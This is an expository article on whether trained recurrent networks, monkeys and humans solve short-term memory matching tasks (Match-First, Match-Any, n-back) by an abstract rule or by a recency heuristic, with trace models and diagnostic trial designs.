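# Testing whether trained neural agents apply an abstract rule or a recency heuristic

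## The tasks and the two strategies

In many tests of short-term memory, a subject sees a series of items and must judge whether the last one matches an earlier item. Psychologists and neuroscientists have long given such tests to people and animals, and researchers now also give them to artificial neural networks. A subject can answer correctly by applying the task's rule, but it can also rely on how recently the last item had appeared before, and the two strategies often produce the same score.

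In the Match-First task, the correct answer is "yes" if the last picture is the same as the first, and "no" otherwise. For example, a trial might show four pictures in the order 2-1-3-1, where each number identifies a picture. A subject who follows the rule remembers picture 2, ignores the next two pictures, compares the final picture 1 with picture 2 and answers "no". A subject who responds to recency doesn't need to remember which picture came first. With a crude version of this strategy, the subject wrongly answers "yes" because picture 1 appeared only two positions earlier and so seems recent. With a more refined version, the subject answers "yes" only if the final picture last appeared three positions back, where the first picture of a four-item list always is. This gives the correct answer, "no", provided the subject can tell two positions from three.

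An agent here is a neural network trained, by reward or on labelled examples, to respond to a sequence of inputs. The sample is the item to remember, distractors are items to ignore, and the test item is the last item, which the agent must judge. An abstract rule is a relation, such as "the last item equals the first", that determines the correct answer whatever the items are. An agent uses the recency heuristic when it answers based on how recently the test item last appeared, whether as the sample or as a distractor. The lag is how many positions back the test item last appeared, so it is 1 if the test item matches the item just before it. A false alarm is a "yes" when the rule requires "no".

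### Four tasks

Wittig, Morgan and colleagues (2016) gave three of the tasks below to humans and monkeys (*Humans and monkeys use different strategies*). Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023) later trained recurrent neural networks on the same three tasks (*Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*). The fourth task, n-back, goes back to Kirchner and is common in research on human working memory, as *Transfer after Working Memory Updating Training* notes. The sequence 2-1-3-1 can illustrate all four tasks.

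| Task | The test item must equal | How the task divides 2-1-3-1 | Correct answer | Lag that goes with "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-Different | the one item before it | two trials, 2-1 and then 3-1 | "no" both times | 1 |
| Match-First | the first item of the list | one list of four | "no" | 3 |
| Match-Any | any earlier item of the list | one list of four | "yes" | 1, 2 or 3 |
| n-back, with n = 2 | the item two positions earlier | part of a running stream | "yes" to the last item | 2 |

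In Same-Different, the list has only two items, so nothing within a trial can mislead the subject. But items from the previous trial can. For example, if 3-1 follows 2-1, the test item is still familiar from the previous trial. Errors caused by items from earlier trials are called proactive interference. Match-Any also has no distractors within the list, because every item in it counts as a match, so a false "yes" again comes from an item in an earlier list. Only in Match-First can an item from the current list be a distractor.

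Tsuda and colleagues used lists of four or eight items for Match-First and Match-Any. They drew the items for these two tasks from a set of 5 or 100, and the items for Same-Different from a set of 2 or 100.

The n-back task has no separate trials. Each item is a test item when it arrives and becomes the comparison item n positions later. Juvina and Taatgen, in *Modeling Control Strategies in the N-Back Task*, point out that this is awkward because an item's memory trace fades gradually but its relevance ends all at once. An item that is the correct match at position n is no longer relevant at position n + 1, when its trace is almost as strong as before.

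Identical pictures can require opposite answers, depending on the task. In *Déjà View*, Shetty and Kreiman (2026) give the example of a cat, a dog and then the same dog. The answer to the last picture is "no" if the task is to remember the first one and "yes" if the task is to detect repetitions. Their network performs five tasks and receives an explicit cue about which one applies.

### Familiarity, recency and lures

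Familiarity is the sense that an item has appeared before, without a record of its role or position. Juvina and Taatgen distinguish it from a judgement of recency, which places the earlier appearance at a particular distance. Familiarity is enough for some tasks. Yakovlev, Amit and Hochstein (2013), in *It's hard to forget*, describe two versions of a task that requires matching to the first item of a list. In the more traditional version, distractors never come back as test items, so a subject who responds to any repetition is always right, whether or not the distractors enter memory. In the other version, distractors recur, and the subject has to ignore those repetitions.

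A distractor that returns in this way is called a lure, which is a test item that appeared recently but for which the rule requires "no". *N-back Training Task Performance* (Harbison, Atkins and Dougherty, 2011) illustrates this with a 2-back task and the letters P-F-D-C. If the fifth letter is D, the answer is "yes". If it is F, the answer is "no", because the letter is familiar but appeared three positions back. C in fifth place would also be a lure, at lag 1.

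An agent can't reject lures by familiarity alone, but it can still use recency. Harbison and colleagues describe two ways to reject a lure. The subject can recollect which item appeared n positions back, or can estimate precisely enough when the familiar item last appeared. The second way is a refined version of the recency heuristic. A low false-alarm rate on lures therefore rules out the crude strategy of saying "yes" to whatever seems recent, but it does not show whether the agent compares items or judges how long ago they appeared.

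A recency responder uses the time since an item last appeared as evidence for its answer, but how it uses that evidence depends on the task. In Same-Different, the smallest lag is evidence for "yes". In Match-Any, any lag within the current list is evidence for "yes", and only older appearances are evidence for "no". In Match-First, the sample is the oldest item in the list, so among the items of the current list, an older appearance is better evidence for "yes". An agent that estimates lags imprecisely will confuse lag 2 with lag 3 more often than it confuses lag 1 with lag 3. Tsuda and colleagues therefore take more frequent false alarms in lists of the form X-A-X-A (lag 2) than in lists of the form X-X-A-A (lag 1) as the mark of recency in Match-First, where A is the test item and X is any other item.

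Even a perfect reading of the lag gives the wrong answer on some trials. In the list 1-3-1-1, Match-First requires "yes" because the last item equals the first. But the test item last appeared at lag 1, so an agent that accepts only lag 3 would answer "no". If the sample never recurs among the distractors and all lists have the same length, exact recency and the rule agree on every trial, so an experiment with only such lists cannot distinguish them.

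### Memorised combinations are a different shortcut

A network can also avoid the rule by memorizing the answer for each pair of items. Match-First with a set of five items has 25 possible pairs of first and last item, and the answer is "yes" for five of them. A network that stored all 25 answers would score perfectly without representing "equals". Same-Different needs only four stored answers with a set of two items, but 10,000 with a set of 100. This shortcut fails on new items because the network has no stored answers for them.

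*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (2020) tested several kinds of neural network on abstract rules, including same/different judgements and patterns such as ABA and ABB. In the hardest condition, the networks trained on the fewest items the task allows and then had to apply the rule to most of the set. Even the simple same/different rule proved quite difficult to extend to new items. According to the paper, networks tend to fit the specific items they trained on, whereas seven-month-old infants detect such patterns and carry them over to new material.

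Animals' responses can also depend on particular items. An abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* describes rhesus monkeys that judged whether a test item had been in a list of four. In one experiment, three monkeys repeated the same 24 trials between 39 and 75 times. Across three experiments, the researchers found that the monkeys' responses could depend on the properties of the test item, its relation to the list, or both.

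A recency strategy does not depend on known items. When a new picture first appears, it leaves a trace that lets the agent tell its second appearance from a first. Yakovlev and colleagues trained two monkeys on a version of Match-Any in which every trial used new images. The monkeys detected 90% or more of the repetitions, almost regardless of how many images came between. Two other monkeys, trained with a fixed set of 16 well-practised images, came close to 90% only when the repetition followed immediately, and did much worse when a few images intervened. Yakovlev and colleagues attribute the success with new images to familiarity, since the animal only has to judge whether it has ever seen the picture. That judgement is of little use with a fixed set, because every picture is familiar.

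Testing a network on new items can rule out that it memorised combinations, but cannot by itself rule out that it relies on recency. New items may even suit a familiarity strategy better than old ones, because no traces of them remain from earlier trials.

### Recurrent networks and reward

Most of the agents in this field are recurrent networks. A recurrent network receives its inputs one at a time and feeds its own activity back into itself. At each step it combines the current item with the pattern of activity from the step before and computes a new pattern, and earlier items can influence the answer only through that pattern. Tsuda and colleagues used a type called long short-term memory, or LSTM, in which the network computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that regulate what it keeps. For a single unit the central equation is

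*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ · *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ · *g*ₜ

Here *c*ₜ is the content of the unit at step *t*, and *g*ₜ is new content, which the network computes from the current item and its previous output. The forget gate *f*ₜ sets how much old content the unit keeps, and the input gate *i*ₜ sets how much new content it adds. A third gate controls how much of the result passes to the rest of the network.

The equation allows both strategies. If *f* stays near 1 and *i* falls to nearly 0 while distractors appear, the unit preserves the sample until the test. If *f* is 0.8 throughout, an item's trace in the unit shrinks by a fifth at every step, to about half after three steps, so its remaining strength indicates the item's age. Networks can also keep identity and time apart. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports that recurrent networks performing *n*-back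 used separate "chronological" subspaces (sets of directions in their space of possible activity) for objects from different moments.

Training sets the network's connection weights, which determine how it uses its gates. Tsuda and colleagues did not give the network the rule in their experiments. It received a reward of +5 for a correct answer after the last item, −5 for a wrong one, and 0 at every other step. At each step it produced a probability for each response and a prediction of the reward to come. The training procedure then adjusted the weights to make the chosen response more likely in the same situation if the reward exceeded the prediction, and less likely if it fell short. The procedure carried these corrections back through the earlier steps of the trial, so they could also change how the network stored the sample. The other common method trains on labelled examples, using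 the correct answer in place of the reward.

The network receives the same reward of +5 whether it compares the test item with the sample or estimates how recently the test item appeared. Training therefore favours the rule over recency only to the extent that it includes trials in which recency gives the wrong answer.

### Why accuracy does not identify the strategy

How much a shortcut lowers accuracy depends on the mix of trials. In the training task of Harbison and colleagues, each sequence had 25 letters: 5 targets, either no lures or 5 lures, and other letters that had last occurred more than ten positions earlier. A subject who says "yes" to any letter from the last ten positions makes no errors in the sequences without lures and gets 20 of 25 letters right, or 80%, in those with 5 lures. The task became harder at 85% correct and easier at 65%, so this subject would have stayed at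 the first level with lures.

Juvina and Taatgen encountered the problem in their own data. Their first study, with 41 volunteers, had about 10 targets and 5 lures in each condition, and not responding to a lure counted as correct. People who did well on targets tended to do badly on lures (correlation −0.53). Some had apparently responded to every repetition, which worked because targets outnumbered lures. The second study, with 52 volunteers, used equal numbers of targets and lures and required participants to reject lures explicitly. The correlation became positive, at 0.43, and accuracy on 2-back lures was 45%, compared with 84% in the first study. Different people took part, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole difference, but the 84% figure clearly overstated how well participants could tell a lure from a target.

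Two strategies may reach the same accuracy even on balanced trials. Juvina and Taatgen built two models of *n*-back in ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human cognition. One rehearses the last *n* items and compares the new item with the rehearsed one, which amounts to applying the rule. The other attaches a time tag to each item and checks whether the interval since its last appearance is the right one. This second model starts with no estimate of the right interval. When it lacks a reliable estimate, it accepts any repeated item as a target and uses the feedback to mark the interval as correct or wrong. Both models reproduced the same fall in accuracy as *n* grew, but only the rehearsal model lost accuracy as the distance from the previous target or lure increased.

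The same difficulty arises when comparing species and when testing networks. Humans and monkeys scored similarly on many versions of the three matching tasks, yet Wittig and colleagues concluded that humans memorised the important images selectively while monkeys relied largely on recency. Wittig and Richmond (2014), in *Monkeys rely on recency of stimulus repetition when solving short-term memory tasks*, had already found that the monkeys' response rates changed linearly with recency. Shetty and Kreiman's network was highly accurate on sample matching when the wrong test images were new, but under some conditions it failed badly when those images were distractors it had just received.

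## What a fading memory trace can solve without the rule

### A trace that weakens with every item

The simplest model of a recency strategy needs one number per item. Each item leaves a trace of strength 1, and every item that follows, including the test item, multiplies that strength by a constant λ between 0 and 1. When the test item arrives, the trace of its last appearance has the strength

*s* = λ^lag

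With λ = 0.7, the strengths at lags 1 to 4 are about 0.70, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. The agent reads the strength imprecisely: Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds to *s*. It answers "yes" if the noisy reading falls between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, which happens with probability

P("yes") = Φ((*b* − *s*)/σ) − Φ((*a* − *s*)/σ)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below *z*. If an item has appeared more than once, only its latest appearance counts.

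Each matching task needs a different range. The table gives the "yes" rates for λ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1. These values are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Task | Accepted range | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-Different | above 0.60 | 84% | 14% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Match-Any, lists of four | above 0.29 | 100% | 98% | 70% | 31% |
| Match-First, lists of four | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.3% | 23% | 60% | 42% |

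A single cut-off is enough for Same-Different and Match-Any, but Match-First needs two. The agent must reject the distractors, whose traces are too strong, and items from earlier lists, whose traces are too weak.

The lower limit works poorly in this example. If the pause between lists causes no fading of its own, the last item of the preceding list is at lag 4, and the agent accepts it in 42% of cases, nearly twice the rate for the more confusing of the two distractors. Items left over from the preceding list are common when the set has five items but rare when it has 100. The agent accepts only 0.6% of items that have left no trace, so its accuracy would rise with the size of the set even though its strategy stayed the same.

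A fading trace is less useful in longer lists. In a list of four, the agent tells the sample from the nearest distractor by the gap between the strengths at lags 2 and 3, which is λ²(1 − λ). This gap is largest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 0.148, so 0.7 is close to the best value. In a list of eight, the gap is λ⁶(1 − λ), which can't exceed 0.057. With noise of 0.1, even a trace with the best λ then barely helps the agent tell the first item from the second.

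### Slope and residual

Wittig and colleagues plotted a serial position curve, the rate of "yes" responses at each lag of the test item, to find out which strategy a subject uses. Tsuda and colleagues summarised the curve for Match-First with two numbers, a slope and a residual. They fitted a straight line to the "yes" rates at the two distractor positions nearest the sample, took its slope, and extended it to the sample's position. The residual is the observed hit rate minus the line's value there.

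In a list of four there are only two distractor positions, so the line passes exactly through both points. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the false-alarm rates at lags 1 and 2 and *h* is the hit rate, then

slope = *f*₁ − *f*₂

residual = *h* − (2*f*₂ − *f*₁)

The horizontal axis runs from the oldest position (−3) on the left to the most recent (−1) on the right, which determines the sign of the slope. For the trace agent, *f*₁ is 0.003, *f*₂ is 0.234 and *h* is 0.603, so the slope is −0.23. The extended line reaches 0.465 at the sample's position, which leaves a residual of about 0.14. An agent that follows the rule imperfectly, with 90% hits and 10% false alarms at both distractor positions, has a slope of 0 and a residual of 0.8.

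Both numbers are necessary. An agent that answers at random has a residual near zero, as does one whose "yes" rate rises in a straight line towards the sample, and only the slope tells them apart. But the two numbers also depend on how precisely the agent reads the trace and on where it sets its limits:

| Agent in Match-First | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 (sample) | Slope | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
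| Trace, range 0.25 to 0.42, noise 0.1 | 0.3% | 23% | 60% | −0.23 | 0.14 |
| Same range, noise 0.03 | 0% | 1% | 99% | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Range 0.25 to 0.50, noise 0.1 | 2% | 53% | 77% | −0.51 | −0.27 |
| "Yes" to any trace above 0.29, noise 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 70% | +0.02 | −0.25 |
| Imperfect rule-follower | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.80 |

With noise of 0.03, the trace agent's line is almost flat and its residual is larger than the rule-follower's, even though it still answers only from how long ago the item appeared. So a large residual and a slope near zero mean that the agent separates the sample from the distractors well, but we can't tell from them how it does so.

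The crude recency responder, which accepts any strong trace, makes slightly more false alarms on the most recent distractor, so its slope has the opposite sign. A negative slope in Match-First is therefore evidence of the refined strategy.

The residual can also mislead. Tsuda and colleagues warn that it may become nonsensically large when the line is steep. For example, if an agent's false-alarm rate is 60% at lag 1 and 10% at lag 2, the line falls to −40% at the sample's position, and a hit rate of only 60% would give a residual of 1.0. They guard against this by testing many separately trained networks and running many trials for each.

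Real traces also need not fade steadily. *Auditory List Memory in Rhesus Monkeys* describes tests of two monkeys on lists of four sounds. When the test came soon after the list, the monkeys remembered the first sounds well and the last ones poorly. After 20 or 30 seconds, they remembered the last sounds well, and the advantage for the first sounds had disappeared. An agent whose memory resembled the monkeys' at short delays could perform well on Match-First by answering "yes" to whichever item left the strongest trace. Its "yes" rate would be highest for the first item and lowest for the last distractor, so it too could produce a negative slope.

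### The first item and the item three back

The first item of a four-item list is always at lag 3, so an agent that performs the 3-back task, comparing the test item with the item three positions back, will answer every Match-First trial of this length correctly. These trials therefore can't show which of the two rules an agent is using. Testing with new items doesn't help, because neither rule depends on particular items.

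The two relations can give different answers when the list length changes. In the five-item list A-X-X-X-A, where A is again the test item, the Match-First rule requires "yes", but a three-back responder answers "no" because the item three back is an X. In X-A-X-X-A, the answers are reversed.

Tsuda and colleagues never mixed lists of four and eight items within a condition, so a network could have scored perfectly by looking three positions back in one case and seven in the other. It could also have used the blank step between trials to identify the first item. Accuracy in these conditions does not show which method the network used.

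Experimenters can vary list length in training or only in testing. If training mixes lists of four to eight items, relying on a fixed lag no longer earns full reward, so the reward favours a different strategy. If training uses only lists of four and testing uses longer ones, a fall in accuracy alone is hard to interpret, because any unfamiliar input may disrupt a network. Answering "no" to A-X-X-X-A and "yes" to X-A-X-X-A would be more informative, because random disruption would not favour that combination of errors.

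In their version of Match-Any, Yakovlev and colleagues varied the number of images per trial from two to seven, and the monkeys did not know the number in advance. Varying the list length in Match-First would make a fading trace much less useful. With λ = 0.7 and lists of four to eight items, the sample's strength could range from 0.34 down to 0.08. An agent that accepted this whole range would also accept most distractors in the longer lists.

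An agent could still rely on recency when list lengths vary by counting the items since the start of the list and accepting only a trace whose age matches the count. It would look for a lag of 5 in a list of six and a lag of 7 in a list of eight. As long as the sample does not recur among the distractors, this agent gives the same answers as one that applies the rule.

### When the test item has appeared twice

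In the trial A-X-A-A, which has the same form as 1-3-1-1, the correct answer under the rule is "yes". But the previous A was at lag 1, where the trace has a strength of 0.7, far above the accepted range. The trace agent of the worked example answers "yes" in 0.3% of such trials. An agent that counts items and looks for a trace of age 3 also fails, because the second appearance of A has replaced the older trace.

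Traces might instead add up. The two appearances of A would then give 0.34 + 0.70 = 1.04, which is even further above the range of 0.25 to 0.42, so the agent would still answer "no". Testing the arrangement A-A-X-A could distinguish the two versions. If only the latest appearance counts, the strength is 0.49 and the agent says "yes" in 23% of trials. If the traces add up, the strength is 0.83 and the agent almost never says "yes".

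A single "yes" to A-X-A-A is weak evidence that an agent follows the rule, since an agent that accepts every familiar item would also say "yes". A more useful test compares responses to A-X-A-A and X-X-A-A. The test item last appeared at lag 1 in both lists, which differ only in whether the first item was also A. The imperfect rule-follower says "yes" to 90% of the A-X-A-A trials and 10% of the X-X-A-A trials. Any agent that uses only the latest appearance must say "yes" equally often to both, whatever its λ, noise or limits. This comparison requires neither fitting a straight line to the data nor assuming a shape for forgetting.

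However, it cannot rule out the three-back responder, which finds A three positions back in A-X-A-A and correctly answers "yes". An experiment needs both repeated samples and varied lengths to distinguish the rule from these two alternatives.

If an experimenter sorts all trials by the test item's latest appearance, A-X-A-A falls among the lag-1 trials. The experimenter would then count a rule-follower's correct "yes" as a false alarm, which would change the slope of the line. Tsuda and colleagues avoid this because the X in their X-X-A-A trials is never A.

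### A honeybee circuit that detects repetition

The trace model does not specify how a network of neurons could hold or use a trace. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018) propose one mechanism for the honeybee in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*. Their simulated bee sees a sample at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze, then faces the two arms one at a time. One arm displays the sample and the other displays a different item. At each arm the bee either enters ("go") or declines ("no-go"), and if it declines, it next faces an arm chosen at random. The reward is behind the sample in the matching task and behind the other item in the non-matching task.

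Repetition weakens the neural response in this model. Each item activates its own subset of neurons called Kenyon cells, of which the full model has 5,000. If a cell was active for the sample at the entrance, the model multiplies that cell's output in the arms by 0.7. Cope and colleagues chose this factor to reproduce recordings from real bees, in which the response of Kenyon cells fell by up to 50% when a stimulus recurred and stayed lower for several minutes. They criticise an earlier model by Arena and colleagues because repetition increased the response in that model, contrary to the recordings.

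A few inhibitory neurons then add up the output of the Kenyon cells. The full response to a new item exceeds these neurons' threshold, but the weakened response to a repeated item does not. The neurons therefore fire for "different" and stay silent for "same", whichever items the bee has seen.

The inhibitory neurons act on two groups of output neurons, GO with strength *v* and NOGO with strength *v*₀. The bee is more likely to enter an arm when GO is more active than NOGO. If an item excites both groups equally, GO activity minus NOGO activity is 0 for a repeated item and *v*₀ − *v* for a new one. The bee can learn to avoid new items by raising *v* and to approach them by lowering it.

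Reward determines the direction. When the bee enters an arm while the inhibitory neurons are active, the model changes *v* by

Δ*v* = −0.03 · (*R* − 2/3)

where *R* is 1 if the bee finds a reward and 0 otherwise. A rewarded entry lowers *v* by 0.01, and an unrewarded one raises it by 0.02. If the bee enters an arm with a repeated item, the inhibitory neurons are silent and *v* does not change. In the matching task, this pathway thus learns only from mistakes, when the bee has entered the arm with the different item. In the non-matching task it learns only from successes.

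Cope and colleagues also explain why simpler forms of learning would not work. Changing the connections from particular Kenyon cells would teach the bee about particular items, which would not help it with new ones. Raising the sensitivity of GO as a whole would strengthen the weak and strong responses in proportion, so the response to the new item would always remain stronger. The separate inhibitory pathway allows learning to reverse which response is stronger.

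Cope and colleagues trained each simulated bee for 60 trials with two items that took turns as the sample, then tested it without reward on two pairs of new items. The simulated bees transferred both tasks to the new items, and their learning curves resembled those of real bees. To find the source of this transfer, Cope and colleagues fixed the inhibitory connections during training and let only the connections from Kenyon cells to the output neurons change. The simulated bees then did no better on the new items than those with all learning turned off.

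Cope and colleagues question whether learning sameness and difference should count as a higher cognitive process, because their model does it with a weakened response, a threshold and a connection that changes with reward. Nothing in the model corresponds to executive control, in which a complex process directs simpler ones. They concede that this is a rather limited form of concept learning, because the weakened response recovers with time in real bees, so the delay between sample and choice must be short. The simulation uses a constant factor of 0.7 for the weakened response, so it does not show how performance would decline with delay.

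The model shows that an agent can pass a test with entirely new items by detecting recent repetition, without applying an abstract rule. The model could not solve Match-First this way. If the bee saw A and then B at the entrance and had to choose A, both items would be repeats when they appeared in the arms. The model would weaken both responses, the inhibitory neurons would not fire, and the bee would have no basis for choosing between the items. The simulated tasks included no such trials.

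### One network for several matching tasks

In *Modeling behavior in different delay match to sample tasks*, Amit, Yakovlev and Hochstein (2013) wanted a single network to reproduce how monkeys behave in several versions of the matching task, with only a few settings changed between versions. Lures were part of the problem they set out to solve.

The network has 5,000 neurons, each either on or off, and every image has its own random group of about 100. Repeatedly presenting an image strengthens the connections within its group until the group can stay active after the image is gone. The active neurons together inhibit the whole network, so as more images enter memory, the inhibition grows and some groups become inactive.

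When an image appears, each neuron in its group switches on with a probability of 0.45, so an image that is not in memory adds about 45 active neurons. If the image is in memory, many of its neurons are already on and the increase is smaller. When 90% of the group is active, for instance, only about 10 neurons are still off, and the image switches on four or five of them. The network signals a match when the increase falls below a threshold of 36 neurons. It does not need to compare the test image with a stored sample or identify which images are in memory.

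This signal alone can't distinguish a sample from a distractor, since any image still active in memory produces a small increase. The answer to a lure therefore depends on whether the distractor has stayed active, which Amit and colleagues control through noise and inhibition.

In the simple version of Match-First, which has no repeated distractors, the network runs with low noise between images, so about 90% of the sample's group becomes active. The noise rises when a distractor arrives. The distractor starts with only 45% of its group active and competes with the sample, which starts at 90%. The distractor's group often falls silent, but sometimes it survives, and the network would then treat a repeat of that distractor as a match. Amit and colleagues compare this with monkeys that had learned the simple version, which at first responded to repeated distractors and needed further training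 to stop.

For the version with repeated distractors, Amit and colleagues also raise the inhibition factor from 0.254 to 0.34. The activity evoked by most distractors now stops soon after they appear. If one returns, it again activates about 45 more neurons, and the network signals no match. When the sample returns, it activates only a few more, because its group is still about 90% active. The network gives the same answers as the rule because the sample's trace is protected from the competition that removes the later images, and so does not fade.

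Match-Any needs no such protection. All images can enter memory, and older ones gradually drop out as new ones arrive. If each image had the same chance λ of surviving each step, the proportion still active at a given lag would be λ^lag. The trace model uses the same formula, but here it gives the probability that an image is in memory at all. Detection became worse at longer lags in both the simulation and the monkeys. The monkeys also did better at a given lag when the list was longer. Amit and colleagues reproduced this by changing the inhibition by 2% after each image. They describe the change as an increase in their methods section but as a decrease in their results section, and only a decrease would help older images survive.

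The network has to clear its memory between trials. It runs through 40 random patterns of activity to do this, but that was not always enough. In the Match-Any simulation, 5.6% of all test presentations led to a false alarm. An image still active from an earlier trial caused the false alarm in 4.9% of presentations, and chance variation in the number of neurons that switched on caused it in the other 0.7%.

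For new images, the network can recognise a repetition by a different signal, higher activity. After one presentation, the connections within an image's group are too weak to keep it active, but they are slightly stronger than before. When the image returns, an average of 16 of its neurons are active at the end of the presentation, compared with 8 for an image that the network has never received. For well-practised images the sign of a repetition was a smaller increase, and in the honeybee model it was a weaker response. An experimenter who looks for a recency signal inside a trained network therefore can't assume that repetition will strengthen the response or that it will weaken it.

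Amit and colleagues state that their network could not solve the version with repeated distractors if the images were new, because nothing would suppress the effect of a distractor's repetition. New images make repetitions easy for the network to detect, but it cannot selectively ignore those of distractors. A test that combines new items with lures would therefore expose a familiarity strategy that a test with new items alone would miss.

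Amit and colleagues chose the settings for noise and inhibition for each task rather than obtaining them through training, and assumed that a brain adjusts them when the task changes. Their simulations show that one circuit can produce either behaviour, but they give no reason to expect that reward would move a network from one setting to the other.

Both circuits also reduce memory to a total, either the summed output of the Kenyon cells or the number of active neurons. Evidence from monkeys suggests that a total can miss part of the information. In *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, researchers recorded from a visual area of the brain while two monkeys judged whether they had seen an image before. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity predicted the monkeys' rate of forgetting better than the total number of nerve impulses did. If artificial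 networks store recency in a similar way, measuring their overall activity could miss it.

### Predicted answers by trial type

The following table applies to Match-First after training on lists of four. "Latest at lag 3" is an agent that reads the age of the latest appearance without error, and "noisy trace" is the agent from the worked example.

| Trial | Rule: equals the first item | Latest at lag 3 | Equals the item three back | Any recent repetition | Noisy trace, rate of "yes" |
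|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-X-X-A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 60% |
| X-A-X-A | no | no | no | yes | 23% |
| X-X-A-A | no | no | no | yes | 0.3% |
| X-X-X-A, with A new | no | no | no | no | 0.6% |
| A-X-A-A | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.3% |
| A-X-X-X-A | yes | no | no | yes | 42% |
| X-A-X-X-A | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% |

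## Error patterns in monkeys and humans

### Seven monkeys and two tasks

The seven monkeys in Wittig and Richmond's experiments performed variants of two tasks that other researchers had used to distinguish selective from nonselective memory. An animal with selective memory stores only the pictures that matter for the task, while one with nonselective memory stores everything it sees and must work out at the test whether a familiar picture matters for the task.

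In one task, a form of Match-Any, the monkey saw a list of pictures and judged whether a test picture matched any of them. Some test pictures came from the preceding list, and for these the correct answer was "no". The monkeys did best when the test picture matched the last picture of the current list, and their rate of "yes" responses depended linearly on recency for pictures from both lists. A monkey that kept the two lists apart would reject pictures from the preceding list however recent they were. Wittig and Richmond therefore concluded that the monkeys had memorised every picture they saw.

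The linear result is compatible with several kinds of forgetting, including exponential decay. Suppose the trace agent from the previous section keeps 80% of a trace at each step, reads it with a noise of 0.3 and answers "yes" to anything above 0.5. Its trace decays exponentially, but its "yes" rates at lags 1 to 4 are 84%, 68%, 52% and 38%, an almost linear decline.

In the other task, Match-First, false alarms were frequent when the test picture matched a distractor from near the beginning of the list. In Match-Any, by contrast, the monkeys said "yes" more often to recent pictures. The refined recency strategy predicts this reversal.

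In a pilot version of Match-First, the "yes" rate depended linearly on recency, whether the test picture matched the first picture or a distractor. Being first had no effect beyond the picture's age, so the residual (the gap between the hit rate and the line through the distractors) would be close to zero. After Wittig and Richmond modified the task, the monkeys recognised the first picture better but still used recency.

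This last result has more than one possible explanation. A monkey that relied only on recency could have improved by judging more precisely how long ago each picture appeared. A monkey that remembered the first picture selectively on half the trials, and relied on recency on the others, would also show better recognition and a remaining effect of recency. Wittig and Richmond's conclusion is compatible with both explanations, since they write that monkeys appear to solve such tasks "often (or exclusively)" with a single nonselective memory that conveys how recently a picture appeared.

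### The same tasks for humans

Researchers had commonly tested monkeys under conditions that were less common in work with humans, so a difference between the species could have come from the conditions. Wittig, Morgan and colleagues (2016) removed this problem by giving both species the same tasks under the same conditions. According to Tsuda and colleagues, who later reproduced the tasks for networks, there were eight variants:

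| Task | Number of pictures in the set | Items per trial, including the test item |
|---|---|---|
| Same-Different | 2 or 100 | 2 |
| Match-First | 5 | 4 |
| Match-First | 100 | 4 or 8 |
| Match-Any | 5 | 4 |
| Match-Any | 100 | 4 or 8 |

Humans and monkeys both did worst on Match-Any. Their errors differed most clearly in Match-First with five pictures and lists of four. Both species responded "yes" most often when the test picture was the first in the list. Humans made false alarms about equally often to the two distractor positions, so a line through their false-alarm rates was nearly flat, and their hit rate was far above it. Monkeys made more false alarms to the second picture than to the third, and their hit rate was close to the line extended to the first position. Tsuda and colleagues chose comparison networks that were 72% to 78% correct, which they describe as close to the monkeys'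 performance, so the monkeys made enough errors for a pattern to appear.

The human curve fits an imperfect rule-follower, but the trace agent in the previous section produced an equally flat line because it read the age of each item with little noise. The curve alone therefore can't show that humans compared the test picture with a stored first picture. They probably did, because humans can be told the rule and can follow it from the start. The monkeys' sloping line and small residual are evidence against accurate selective memory, but weaker evidence about what the monkeys did instead.

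Because monkeys and humans use different strategies, Wittig and colleagues urge caution in using results from monkeys to draw conclusions about the mechanisms of human working memory.

### Did list length vary?

The contrasting curves come from a variant in which every list had four pictures. On such lists, a fixed-lag strategy of always looking three positions back gives the same answers as the Match-First rule, so the curves cannot rule out this strategy in either species.

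Tsuda and colleagues write that the lists had four or eight items depending on the variant, but they do not make clear whether a monkey was given both lengths in the same session. If each session had only one length, a monkey could have used a different fixed lag for each length. A single fixed lag would have failed in a session that mixed them, but only for lists from the set of 100, because lists from the set of five were all the same length.

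A monkey that looked exactly three positions back would reject both distractors equally well. The monkeys accepted the second picture more often than the third, so if they used a fixed-lag strategy, it was imprecise and therefore the same as the refined recency heuristic.

Wittig and Richmond's Match-Any results don't depend on this question, because that task has no single correct lag.

### Interference from earlier trials

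Monkeys often do worse when an experiment uses few items, because the same items recur across trials. Yakovlev and colleagues recount an early experiment by Mishkin and Delacour in which monkeys had to choose the sample over another object. The monkeys did very poorly when every trial used the same two objects and far better when the objects were always new. The familiar object is the correct choice when the objects are new, but when the same two recur, both are familiar and the monkey must remember which it saw last.

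Sounds produce the same effect. In one set of experiments, monkeys heard two sounds in turn and judged whether they were the same. Accuracy was lower with smaller sets of sounds, mainly because the monkeys wrongly responded "same" more often. With a set of four sounds, lengthening the pause between trials from 5 to 10 seconds improved accuracy by reducing these errors. Lengthening it to 20 seconds did not improve accuracy further.

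Set size matters so much because it affects how likely a sound is to have occurred in the preceding trial. If half of all trials contain two different sounds and the other half repeat one, a trial contains 1.5 different sounds on average. When the experimenter draws at random from four sounds, any given sound has a 37.5% chance of having occurred in the preceding trial. The chance falls to about 19% with eight sounds and 1.5% with 100.

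Familiarity left over from earlier trials pushes the animal towards answering "same", which should help when the sounds match and hurt when they differ. Bigelow and Poremba (2013), in *Auditory Memory in Monkeys*, used eight sounds per session and a delay of 5 seconds, and they stress that interference helped performance as well as harming it. Overall accuracy combines these two effects, which is another reason to count false alarms separately.

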